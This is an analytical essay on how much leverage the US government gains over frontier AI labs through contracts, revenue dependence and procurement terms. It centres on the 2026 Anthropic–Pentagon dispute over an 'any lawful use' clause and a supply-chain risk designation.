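# How much leverage government dependence gives the state over frontier AI labs

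## What leverage means and which decisions it could reach

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The United States government buys their models, decides which of their staff may see classified information, issues permits they need and writes rules they have to follow. Each of these roles gives officials something to grant or withhold, and so a possible way to change what a lab does. How much officials can change is disputed, and Anthropic and the Pentagon have been fighting over part of that question in court since March 2026.

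The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. It uses AI models for military work, some of it on classified networks. Anthropic says it was the first frontier lab to put models on those networks and that it has supported the military since June 2024. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026). Civilian agencies buy AI too, often inside another company's product. For example, the design-software maker Figma sells federal agencies AI features built on Anthropic's model, Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). Some civilian agencies matter to the labs more as regulators than as customers, because they license exports, review mergers and rule on permits.

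The labs get revenue, access and official permission from the government in exchange for technology that it does not build at the same level itself.

### Leverage, influence, control and ownership

People use the many words for power in subtly different ways, as Dahl (1957) remarked in *The Concept of Power*. Here, leverage means the state's ability to change a lab's decision by making refusal harmful to the lab or compliance beneficial, while the lab still makes the choice.

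Influence works by persuasion. Zelditch's encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Power* distinguishes it from power by whether compliance depends on being watched. A persuaded party complies even when unobserved, while a party that fears a penalty or wants a reward complies only where the other side can see. For example, officials exercise influence if they convince a lab's staff that a model could help someone make a pathogen, and the staff add safeguards.

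Control means that the government decides a matter regardless of what the lab prefers, for example by ordering it not to release a model. Hinting that such an order may come is leverage. Ownership means legal title to the company, and a government can gain a good deal of control without it. Some writers expect "soft nationalization", in which government control grows through many partial measures.

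By definition, leverage requires that the lab do something it would not otherwise have done, and that the reward or penalty depend on the lab's answer. Both conditions are hard to check. The Anthropic dispute is partly about the second. Anthropic's contracts forbade the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, demanded an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then excluded Claude from its supply chain. Anthropic calls this retaliation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority of a federal appeals court accepted the Pentagon's account that having Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk. If a department would drop a supplier whatever its answer,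 because it distrusts the product, it is not using leverage, even though the supplier loses just as much money.

### Threats, promises and compliance without a demand

Whether an offer counts as a promise or a threat depends on what the lab already expects. Baldwin (1971), in *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, defined a promise as an offer to lift the target above its baseline of expectations, and a threat as a warning that it will end up below. A $100 bonus is no reward to a worker who expected $200. Baselines also move, and Baldwin pointed out that a reward may lay the groundwork for a later threat. A Pentagon contract is a reward when a lab first wins it, but once the lab has hired people who depend on that revenue, the government can threaten to take the contract away.

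Zelditch doubts that anyone can separate rewards from penalties in practice, since withholding a reward amounts to imposing a penalty. The two may be equivalent for a lab's finances, but they place different demands on the government. Officials have to do the most when a promise works, because they must then deliver the reward, or when a threat fails and they must carry it out. This gives them a reason to threaten something large. Baldwin observed that a party unsure of success will tend to scale a promise down and build a threat up. But he also thought that threats provoke resistance and make the target less willing to cooperate later, even on other matters.

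Sometimes one party complies without being asked because it can guess what the other would do, which the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the law of anticipated reactions. After a government order to Anthropic in June 2026, an analyst suggested that OpenAI might think twice before releasing its next model, for fear that the same kind of order would cost it billions in revenue (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). This was a forecast, not evidence that OpenAI held anything back. Such compliance would make leverage hard to measure, because it leaves no letter or deadline behind and looks from outside like a company changing its mind.

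### Power as the other side's dependence

Why should a government be able to move one lab and not another? The usual starting point is Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*. Emerson, a sociologist, objected to talk of "powerful" people or groups, because power belongs to a relation: someone who dominates one party may be at the mercy of another. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could potentially overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

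P(A over B) = D(B on A)

In Emerson's account, B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants the things A controls and falls as B finds them more easily elsewhere, though he left the exact form of that function to be settled by evidence. The size of a contract is therefore a poor measure of dependence by itself. A lab might replace a large lost sale within weeks, yet be unable to do without one cheap permit for a data centre.

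A may also depend on B, so a second equation describes B's power over A. If the Pentagon relies on a lab's model and has no good substitute, the lab has power over the Pentagon. In Emerson's account, one party's power does not cancel out the other's. Two parties that need each other badly can each put heavy pressure on the other, and the difference between their dependences determines which has the advantage.

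Emerson also worked out how the weaker side can escape, and there are exactly four ways. Put in terms of a lab facing a government, the lab can:

- care less about government business;
- find the same money or permissions elsewhere;
- make the government want its models more;
- cut off the government's alternatives, for instance by agreeing with rival labs on common terms.

The last of these is difficult for competitors. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March 2026, but only in their personal capacities.

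In a fifth response, which Emerson called cost reduction, the weaker party changes its values so that compliance hurts less. This leaves the imbalance unchanged. A lab might come to regard a military use it once forbade as ordinary, or even as a duty. Its staff would then feel no pressure, but the lab would be just as exposed to the next demand.

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, applied the idea to firms and added evidence about governments. Israeli managers whose firms sold a larger share of their output to the government said they would give up more profit to invest in a development area the government had created. American defence contractors that depended more on government sales gave more positive replies to women seeking jobs, at a time when the law required affirmative action. Both results fit the theory, but they are correlations. The Israeli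 result also relies on what managers said they would do, and a positive reply to a job-seeker is easy to give. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a firm would respond to a demand that its founders regard as a matter of conscience.

The later record is mixed. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) reviews every study in 29 leading journals that cited the book between 1978 and 2011, and finds that most cited it only in passing. When researchers did derive hypotheses from it, for example about mergers or board appointments, the evidence largely supported them. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) is more cautious about the original findings on mergers and boards because they compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for an individual firm.

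Wry and colleagues thought most scholars had missed that a firm depends on several outside parties that want different things. A lab that gives the Pentagon what it asks for may lose staff, private customers or a foreign government's trust. Pressure from these groups gives the lab more reason to refuse.

### When a lab yields

These ideas fit into a simple rule. A lab yields to a demand when

p × C + F > K

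where p is the chance that the government carries out its threat, C is the lab's loss if it does, F is the value of the favours that the lab gains by complying, and K is the cost of complying. A lab that refuses can expect to lose p × C. A lab that complies pays K and collects F. Complying is the better choice when F − K is greater than −(p × C), which is the same inequality rearranged.

The rule matches the research on power that Zelditch reports, in which compliance becomes more likely as the reward or penalty grows, the threat becomes more credible and alternatives become fewer. The rule accounts for alternatives in C, which counts only the loss that the lab cannot recover elsewhere. Following Baldwin, the rule counts a favour that the lab already expects in C and only a new favour in F.

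A threat that would also hurt the government has a lower p. Carrying it out may mean removing a working model from military systems, fighting a lawsuit or frightening other suppliers. The more this would hurt, the less likely officials are to follow through, and a lab that knows this will discount the threat.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a government wants a lab to drop one of its safety rules. Dropping it would cost the lab $1 billion (K) because staff and customers would leave, and the government hints at new business worth $50 million (F).

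| Invented threat | p | C | p × C + F | Lab's choice, with K at $1,000m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the lab's own contract | 0.9 | $100m | $140m | Refuses |
| Bar government contractors from using the lab's models | 0.5 | $4,000m | $2,050m | Yields |
| The same bar, when the government badly needs the models itself | 0.2 | $4,000m | $850m | Refuses |

The state would almost certainly carry out its threat to cancel the contract, but the threat achieves nothing because the contract is small. The threat of the wide penalty works even if there is only a 50 percent chance (p) that the state carries it out. It stops working once p falls below about 24 percent, which is (K − F) ÷ C.

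The Anthropic case showed something like the gap between the first two rows. The contract was worth $200 million, but Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled business, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's archive entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges declined to suspend the Pentagon's decision and spoke of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Other firms can add to the damage by being cautious. After the Pentagon won in the appeals court, lawyers writing in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

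Anthropic still refused. This is consistent with the rule, because K can include things that have no market price, and Anthropic said that no punishment would change its position on surveillance or autonomous weapons. But a company in a negotiation has reason to say this whether or not it is true. Anyone can also pick a value of K afterward that makes the outcome look inevitable, so the rule explains the outcome only when there is separate evidence for its terms.

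It also treats each demand as the last. A lab that expects yielding to invite further demands should add them to K. Once the government has carried out a threat, the loss has already begun and officials can no longer use that threat to press the lab. They can still offer to lift the penalty, which then works as a favour. Baldwin illustrates this with a person who tips a boat so that the offer to stop will be worth something.

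### Three kinds of decision

Power over one sort of act need not extend to another. Three sorts matter most here.

Model release covers when a lab puts out a new model, who may use it and what testing comes first. Safety rules include the usage policy, which lists what a lab's contracts forbid customers to do, and the lab's own standards for when a model is too dangerous to train or sell. Research priorities are choices about what to build and study, such as whether scarce researchers and computing power go to military tools, commercial products or safety work.

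These decisions differ in how easily an official can check the result. Officials can see whether a model is on sale and can read a contract clause. Research is much harder to follow from outside, because a lab could promise to drop a project and merely rename it, or quietly abandon one that nobody had asked it to drop. If leverage depends on seeing whether the other side has complied, as Zelditch argues, it should be strongest over release and contract terms and weakest over research. Anticipation could reverse that order, because a lab that acts on its guesses about what officials want does so without being checked. The analyst in Roytburg's article warned of such a "chilling effect" on research.

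### Timeline, 2025 and 2026

Bot Mutiny and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse supply most of the dates in the dispute. A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems.

- July 2025: Anthropic signs a $200 million contract with the Pentagon.
- September 2025: The Pentagon begins to call itself the Department of War.
- January 2026: Hegseth tells the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.
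- 24 February 2026: Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term.
- 26 February 2026: Anthropic refuses.
- 27 February 2026: Hegseth publicly directs the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- 3 March 2026: Hegseth makes the formal determination, and Anthropic receives notice the next day.
- 6 March 2026: The Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.
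- 9 March 2026: Anthropic sues in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and in a district court in California.
- 8 April 2026: The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the designation while it hears the case.
- 1 June 2026: Anthropic announces that it has confidentially filed draft papers for a share sale, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.
- 16 June 2026: Roytburg reports a new standoff between Anthropic and the administration, over a government order.
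- 27 August 2026: The California court rules that the Pentagon's designation was unlawful retaliation, by AllMind's account.
- 25 September 2026: The D.C. Circuit, ruling under a separate statute, upholds the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one.
- 13 October 2026: Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.
- 20 November 2026: With that request still open, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judges a rehearing likely.

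## How much of the labs' revenue comes from governments

Anthropic gets less than 1 percent of its annual revenue from government agency contracts, according to a prospectus figure reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). xAI, by contrast, belongs to SpaceX, which made about a fifth of its 2025 sales to US government agencies. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the best-known contracts allow only a rough estimate of the upper and lower limits on the share of revenue that comes from governments.

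These shares give a first estimate of C in the yield rule, the loss a lab suffers if the government carries out its threat. If officials threaten only to stop buying, the lab's direct loss cannot exceed what they spend on its products.

### Anthropic

A company must publish its accounts before selling shares to the American public, and Anthropic did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, Anthropic will take in about $50 billion this year, and 1 percent of that is roughly $500 million.

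In March, Anthropic expected government work to matter more than this. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the California court that the company had expected more than $500 million of annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers in 2026. Existing and expected Pentagon contracts accounted for more than $150 million of recurring revenue, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Recurring revenue projects the current pace of sales over a full year, so at a fast-growing company it exceeds the revenue already earned.

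Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic's total revenue had just passed $19 billion on a similar measure. The forecast of half a billion dollars in government sales is about 2.6 percent of that. This probably overstates the share Anthropic had in mind, because it compares a forecast with a total that was still growing.

The share ended up lower for two likely reasons: private sales grew enormously, with third-quarter revenue twelve times what it had been a year earlier, and the government stopped buying. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the health department then announced that it would disable Claude, the Treasury removed it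 within a week, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic.

The court suspended the President's order on 26 March, but its ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic and move to other suppliers. The figure of less than 1 percent may therefore partly reflect the dispute, and it is weak evidence of how much the government would otherwise have bought.

### xAI and SpaceX

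SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, merged with xAI in February 2026. Its prospectus reported about $18.7 billion in 2025 revenue, one-fifth of it from the US government, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The government's share comes to roughly $3.7 billion. The $18.7 billion includes revenue from xAI and the social network X, although they were separate companies at the time.

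The totals don't show how much of the $3.7 billion went to xAI's models. The venture investor Tunguz breaks the 2025 revenue down into $11.4 billion from Starlink satellite internet, $4.1 billion from space launches and $3.2 billion from AI, which includes advertising on X. Government purchases were larger than the entire AI business, so on these figures alone the government could have supplied all of the AI revenue or none of it. Rockets and satellites probably account for most of the government's spending, since they were SpaceX's business long before it owned a lab.

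The share has probably fallen since. SpaceX's AI unit took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*, 2026) and $7.6 billion in the third (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). Much of the growth came from renting out computing power and from buying Cursor, which makes a coding tool, so it is a poor guide to sales of xAI's model, Grok. SpaceX's total revenue in the third quarter was $14.6 billion (Boucher, *SpaceX Q3 2026*, 2026). If federal agencies kept buying at their 2025 pace of about $0.9 billion a quarter, they supplied about 6 percent of that total, though they may well have bought more.

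The share of a parent company's revenue that comes from governments arguably gives the state more leverage than the lab's own share does. An official who wanted to change how xAI releases Grok could hint that the launch contracts of its parent, SpaceX, were at risk. Those contracts are worth far more than what the government pays for the chatbot, and SpaceX told investors that good relations with US agencies are critical to its business, according to Deccan Chronicle. But the threat would be less credible because the government needs SpaceX's rockets.

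### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The Pentagon also made AI agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI in mid-2025, each with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. If it spent the full amount with one company in a single year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed that level by the end of 2025, so the agreement alone probably accounts for less than 1 percent of its 2026 revenue. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has sales of several hundred billion dollars a year, so its share would be below 0.1 percent.

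Each of these bounds covers only one Pentagon agreement. Google also sells governments cloud computing and office software, and OpenAI has other public-sector customers, so both companies get a larger share of their revenue from governments than the Pentagon agreements imply.

### Contract ceilings and nominal prices

The court's order describes a two-year agreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon worth "up to" $200 million. The Pentagon may spend up to that limit but does not have to, so if officials order little work, the lab earns little even if the agreement is never cancelled. News coverage often treats the $200 million as money that Anthropic had and then lost. For example, *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon* (Minevich, 2026) says the administration cancelled "a $200 million contract".

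Even if the Pentagon had spent the maximum, spending would have averaged $100 million a year. Ramasamy described recurring revenue of more than $150 million, which suggests that he was counting other Pentagon work, including contracts Anthropic had not yet won.

Contracts with civilian agencies can be worth even less in cash. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to the executive, legislative and judicial branches through the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government. The GSA paid a dollar or less in each of its 2025 deals with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so losing one of these deals would cost a lab almost no current revenue.

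Labs presumably accept these prices because they hope officials will come to rely on the product and pay full price later. The low prices also make revenue a poor measure of how much the government uses a model. When the health department cut off Claude, it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that some of them were using it.

### Sales through contractors and cloud providers

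Government agencies often get a lab's model through another company. Suppose an agency pays a contractor $10 million for a tool that summarises documents. The contractor runs the tool on Claude, which it rents through a cloud provider for $1 million, and the cloud provider passes most of that to Anthropic. Anthropic's customer is the cloud provider, so a count of Anthropic's contracts with government agencies would miss this revenue, even though it came from federal spending.

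Such arrangements are common. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through partner companies' platforms since March 2025, four months before Anthropic signed its own agreement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that defence contractors also sell products to the government that contain Claude or that they built with its help. At the State Department, the instruction was to "strip them out as a sub", meaning to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor.

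One Anthropic partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, said the switch eliminated more than $100 million in anticipated revenue, according to The Standard. That is about as much as the Pentagon agreement could have paid in an average year. But anticipated revenue is easy to overstate, and Smith gave the figure to a court that Anthropic wanted to persuade.

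There is no good total for indirect sales. PitchBook (2026) puts businesses' share of Anthropic's revenue at 80 percent, which includes an unknown amount from government contractors. Some of what contractors pay is for federal projects, and the rest is for ordinary commercial work, such as when an aircraft maker's engineers use Claude on a civilian plane. A government that only stops its own purchases does not affect the commercial part. That would take a wider penalty, which is why Anthropic's estimate of its possible losses was in the billions of dollars.

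### What losing every federal contract would cost

Suppose the government is certain to end its contracts if a lab refuses a demand (p = 1) and offers nothing new if it complies (F = 0). The yield rule then reduces to C > K, so the lab complies only if that costs less than the lost sales. The table shows those sales as a share of 2026 revenue, on the assumption that fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's and that each Pentagon contract's ceiling is spread evenly over two years.

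| Company and sales lost | Loss per year | Revenue in 2026 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Pentagon agreement at its ceiling | $100m | $50.2bn | 0.2% |
| Anthropic: Pentagon recurring revenue, as described in March | $150m | $50.2bn | 0.3% |
| Anthropic: all public-sector recurring revenue, as expected in March | $500m | $50.2bn | 1.0% |
| OpenAI: Pentagon agreement at its ceiling | $100m | above $20bn | below 0.5% |
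| Alphabet: Pentagon agreement at its ceiling | $100m | several hundred billion | below 0.1% |
| xAI: Pentagon agreement at its ceiling | $100m | above $16bn (SpaceX's AI unit) | below 0.7% |
| SpaceX: all US agencies, at 2025 levels | $3.7bn | $19bn to $58bn | 6% to 20% |

The range for SpaceX is wide because its revenue grew quickly. The lower percentage is calculated as if the company earned its third-quarter revenue in every quarter of 2026, and the higher one as if its revenue had not grown since 2025. The rows for OpenAI, Alphabet and xAI cover only one agreement each, so they are minimum estimates of what losing every federal contract would cost.

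For Anthropic, the direct loss of $500 million is tiny, less than three days' revenue at the third-quarter rate of about $184 million a day. The company also has plenty of money to absorb it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) then offered 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise at least another $56 billion before fees.

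Revenue may be the wrong measure, though. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and has promised to spend about $895 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. Government sales of $125 million a quarter no longer look trivial next to that loss. But the company also spent $5.0 billion that quarter on short-term computing commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts for the same capacity. When a customer leaves, a lab that is short of computers can cut its short-term rentals or use the same machines to serve someone else. This makes the lost sales easier to replace, which lowers C.

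A threat to stop buying should therefore win small concessions from Anthropic but not large ones. The negotiations fit this prediction. When the Pentagon asked for an "any lawful use" clause, Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two it considered essential. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic may have dropped the others for reasons unrelated to money, such as a wish to support the military.

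### Later sales, prestige and feedback

A government contract can be worth more to a lab than the revenue it brings in. A small contract may lead to a large one, having a military customer may impress private buyers, and a lab may learn things from classified work that it could not learn elsewhere. If so, revenue shares understate how much the labs depend on the government.

Later sales are the easiest of these to estimate. Ramasamy said that the pace of Anthropic's public-sector revenue had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that the company projected multiple billions of dollars from this business within five years. If that meant $3 billion a year, for example, the government's share would be 4.4 percent even if Anthropic stopped growing today, with total revenue of about $68 billion a year. If the company doubled in size, the share would be 2.2 percent. That would be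 several times the present figure but still well below SpaceX's share in 2025.

The argument from prestige is harder to test, but Anthropic's revenue is some evidence against it. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, just after the President and Hegseth had publicly denounced the company, so private buyers evidently did not need the government's endorsement to buy Claude. Growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to stronger competition and unpopular models.

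But nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without the dispute, and the injunction of 26 March shielded it from part of the damage. More than a hundred business customers also wrote to Anthropic, alarmed by an official finding that the company was a security risk. Such a finding hurts a company's reputation much more than losing a contract does.

The court record suggests that Anthropic learns less from classified use of Claude than one might expect. The company cannot see what the Pentagon types into Claude or directly observe how the military uses it. The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version themselves, and Anthropic only responds to their comments and requests. These facts come from Anthropic's own declarations, and the company had a motive to stress its lack of access because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to sabotage its models. But the government did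 not rebut the declarations.

Labs can still learn from government customers. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, without needing access to secret information.

Labs behave as though government work is worth more than it pays. They accepted nominal prices from the GSA. Anthropic went further in April 2026, while it was suing the government, and committed "substantial resources, at no cost to national security customers" to securing critical software, according to its declaration to the court. The labs may hope for later sales, and Anthropic may be acting on its stated commitment to national security. Or the labs may want to stay on good terms with officials who also control exports and permits, a benefit that would not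 appear as government revenue in a prospectus.

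## Contract terms and the threat to end a contract

A government buyer can change how it uses a lab's model, and sometimes the model itself, by insisting on specific contract terms. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over one such term.

### Usage policies and the "any lawful use" clause

Anthropic has never offered a customer a model without a usage policy, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit. The firms that gave the Pentagon access to Claude accepted a version of the policy with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers get. By January 2026, that version allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting a weapon choose and kill its targets without a human decision.

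The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions. The commercial version of Claude runs with software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes interrupt it. On Claude Gov, the equivalent software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. If an officer had used Claude for something the policy forbade, Anthropic could at most have complained of a breach of contract, and only if somebody told it about the use.

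An "any lawful use" clause removes such prohibitions. Suppose an agency buys the location records of a million Americans from a data broker, and an analyst wants a model to search them for patterns. Anthropic's policy would forbid this as mass surveillance. Under the clause, the search only has to be lawful. Defense One (2026) explained that military AI then has to meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force.

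Hegseth made the clause standard on 9 January 2026, in one of three memoranda the Pentagon issued that day (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (R Street Institute, *Tech leader*). He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also ordered tests of models' "objectivity" within 90 days, as a main criterion for choosing what to buy. Unlike the clause, which changes what a customer may do with a model, these tests reward labs for changing how the model answers.

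### Termination for convenience

The government can end an ordinary federal contract whenever officials decide that doing so is in the government's interest, even if the supplier has not breached it. This is called termination for convenience. The government then pays for the work already done and some of the costs of winding up, but not for the profit the supplier expected on the rest. A private customer that ended a contract early would normally owe that profit as damages. Officials can also terminate for cause or default, but only if the supplier has breached the contract.

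The Pentagon's July 2025 deals with the labs are "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside standard procurement rules, according to The Decoder. The Pentagon's right to end each agreement therefore depends on its text. In practice the wording matters little, because the Pentagon can stop ordering work instead.

Termination is a very credible threat if the government has another supplier, since officials can carry it out quickly without having to prove anything.

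### From GenAI.mil to the deadline

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian staff access to AI models. The Pentagon said Anthropic would first have to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

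Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract wording from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Amodei objected to autonomous warfare mainly on technical grounds, arguing that Claude could not yet do it reliably and that a mistake could kill civilians or American troops. On surveillance, he argued that legislators had not written existing law with AI in mind, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

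Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI against their own people. According to news reports, Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

On 23 February the Pentagon gained an alternative to Claude, the only model then available on its classified systems, when xAI agreed to supply Grok for "all lawful use", according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

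Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, the next day. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

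Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. President Trump issued his order to federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, and Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour after the order.

The negotiation continued anyway. On the morning of 4 March, Michael told Amodei, after seeing his latest draft, "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, but they may have been closer on wording than their public statements suggested.

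### Whether the Defense Production Act could change the terms

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry toward military needs. Its best-known power lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other business, and a company able to fill such an order generally has to accept it. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. In March 2020, President Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators.

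The Act would clearly have helped the Pentagon if Anthropic had served other customers first. But Anthropic was willing to deliver Claude. The dispute was over the conditions attached to it, and the law on such conditions is much less clear.

The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale", or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic attaches a usage policy to every sale, so it could have relied on the first ground. It could also have argued under the second that an unrestricted Claude was a product it had never offered.

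The Pentagon had answers to both grounds for refusal. Anthropic had already rewritten its policy for military customers, so its terms were hardly fixed, and the Pentagon wanted the same software it was already using. The regulations also let the Commerce Department override these grounds. The statute lets the president set conditions when he allocates services, but it is uncertain whether a court would read that as a power to rewrite a software licence.

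Forcing a lab to retrain a model would be harder than making it drop a contract clause. A lawyer can delete a clause in minutes, but engineers have to do new work to change a model whose training makes it refuse some requests. Anthropic would probably have argued that the First Amendment protects its choices about how Claude answers.

Even a valid order is an odd thing to threaten. If Hegseth could impose the clause, he would have control and would not need leverage. Anthropic would lose its restrictions whether or not it agreed, so being forced would cost it about as much as giving in, which makes C roughly equal to K. The yield rule then becomes:

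p > 1 − F/K

If the favours on offer made up for a tenth of the harm that complying would do to Anthropic, it should have yielded rather than waited only if it thought the government was more than 90 percent likely to issue the order and win in court. A lab might even prefer an order to an agreement, because it could tell its staff that it had no choice.

The two threats were also hard to reconcile, since it would be odd to compel a company to supply the military if its product endangers military systems. Anthropic called the combination paradoxical. The threats make more sense as bargaining, because each gave Anthropic a reason not to refuse. But making both at once weakened Hegseth's claim that he feared the product. He went ahead with the designation and never invoked the Act against Anthropic.

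### The argument over a veto

The Pentagon's main argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and commanders answer for breaking them. Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" adding limits that no legislature had approved. The clause already allows only legal operations. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, a commander using several models would have to follow several companies' rules as well as the law.

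A further, practical argument is that "mass surveillance" has no agreed boundary, so an officer in a crisis might not know whether a request counts as it. Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of something essential keeping control over lawful military uses, because this creates "operational uncertainty".

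Anthropic agrees that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. It denies that it ever asked to approve operations, and Amodei said he knew of no operation that the restrictions had obstructed. He also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about. In the company's view, it was declining to sell Claude for two purposes, which any supplier may do, and the Pentagon had worked under the same limits for more than a year. It also thinks legality is too weak a test for a technology the law does not yet cover, or for a weapon that does not work reliably.

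The word "veto" is only partly accurate. Anthropic could not stop an operation once Claude was installed. But to honour its contracts, the Pentagon would have had to obey the restrictions, and if Michael's account of the phone call is right, Anthropic would have made the final decision on exceptions.

The strength of the Pentagon's argument depends on what other models it can buy. When Claude was the only model on classified systems, Anthropic's refusal could leave the military without a model for a given purpose. After xAI's deal, the Pentagon could turn to another supplier, but switching took time. In September it was still moving its classified work off Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

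### What the other labs accepted

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) names the firms as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle. The Pentagon described the purpose as "lawful operational use", according to Army Times (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only AI lab to have refused such terms.

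Most of the contracts' wording remains secret. Warren, a Democratic senator, complained to Hegseth in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that he had released "virtually no details". OpenAI has published part of its contract, and reporters have obtained some of Google's.

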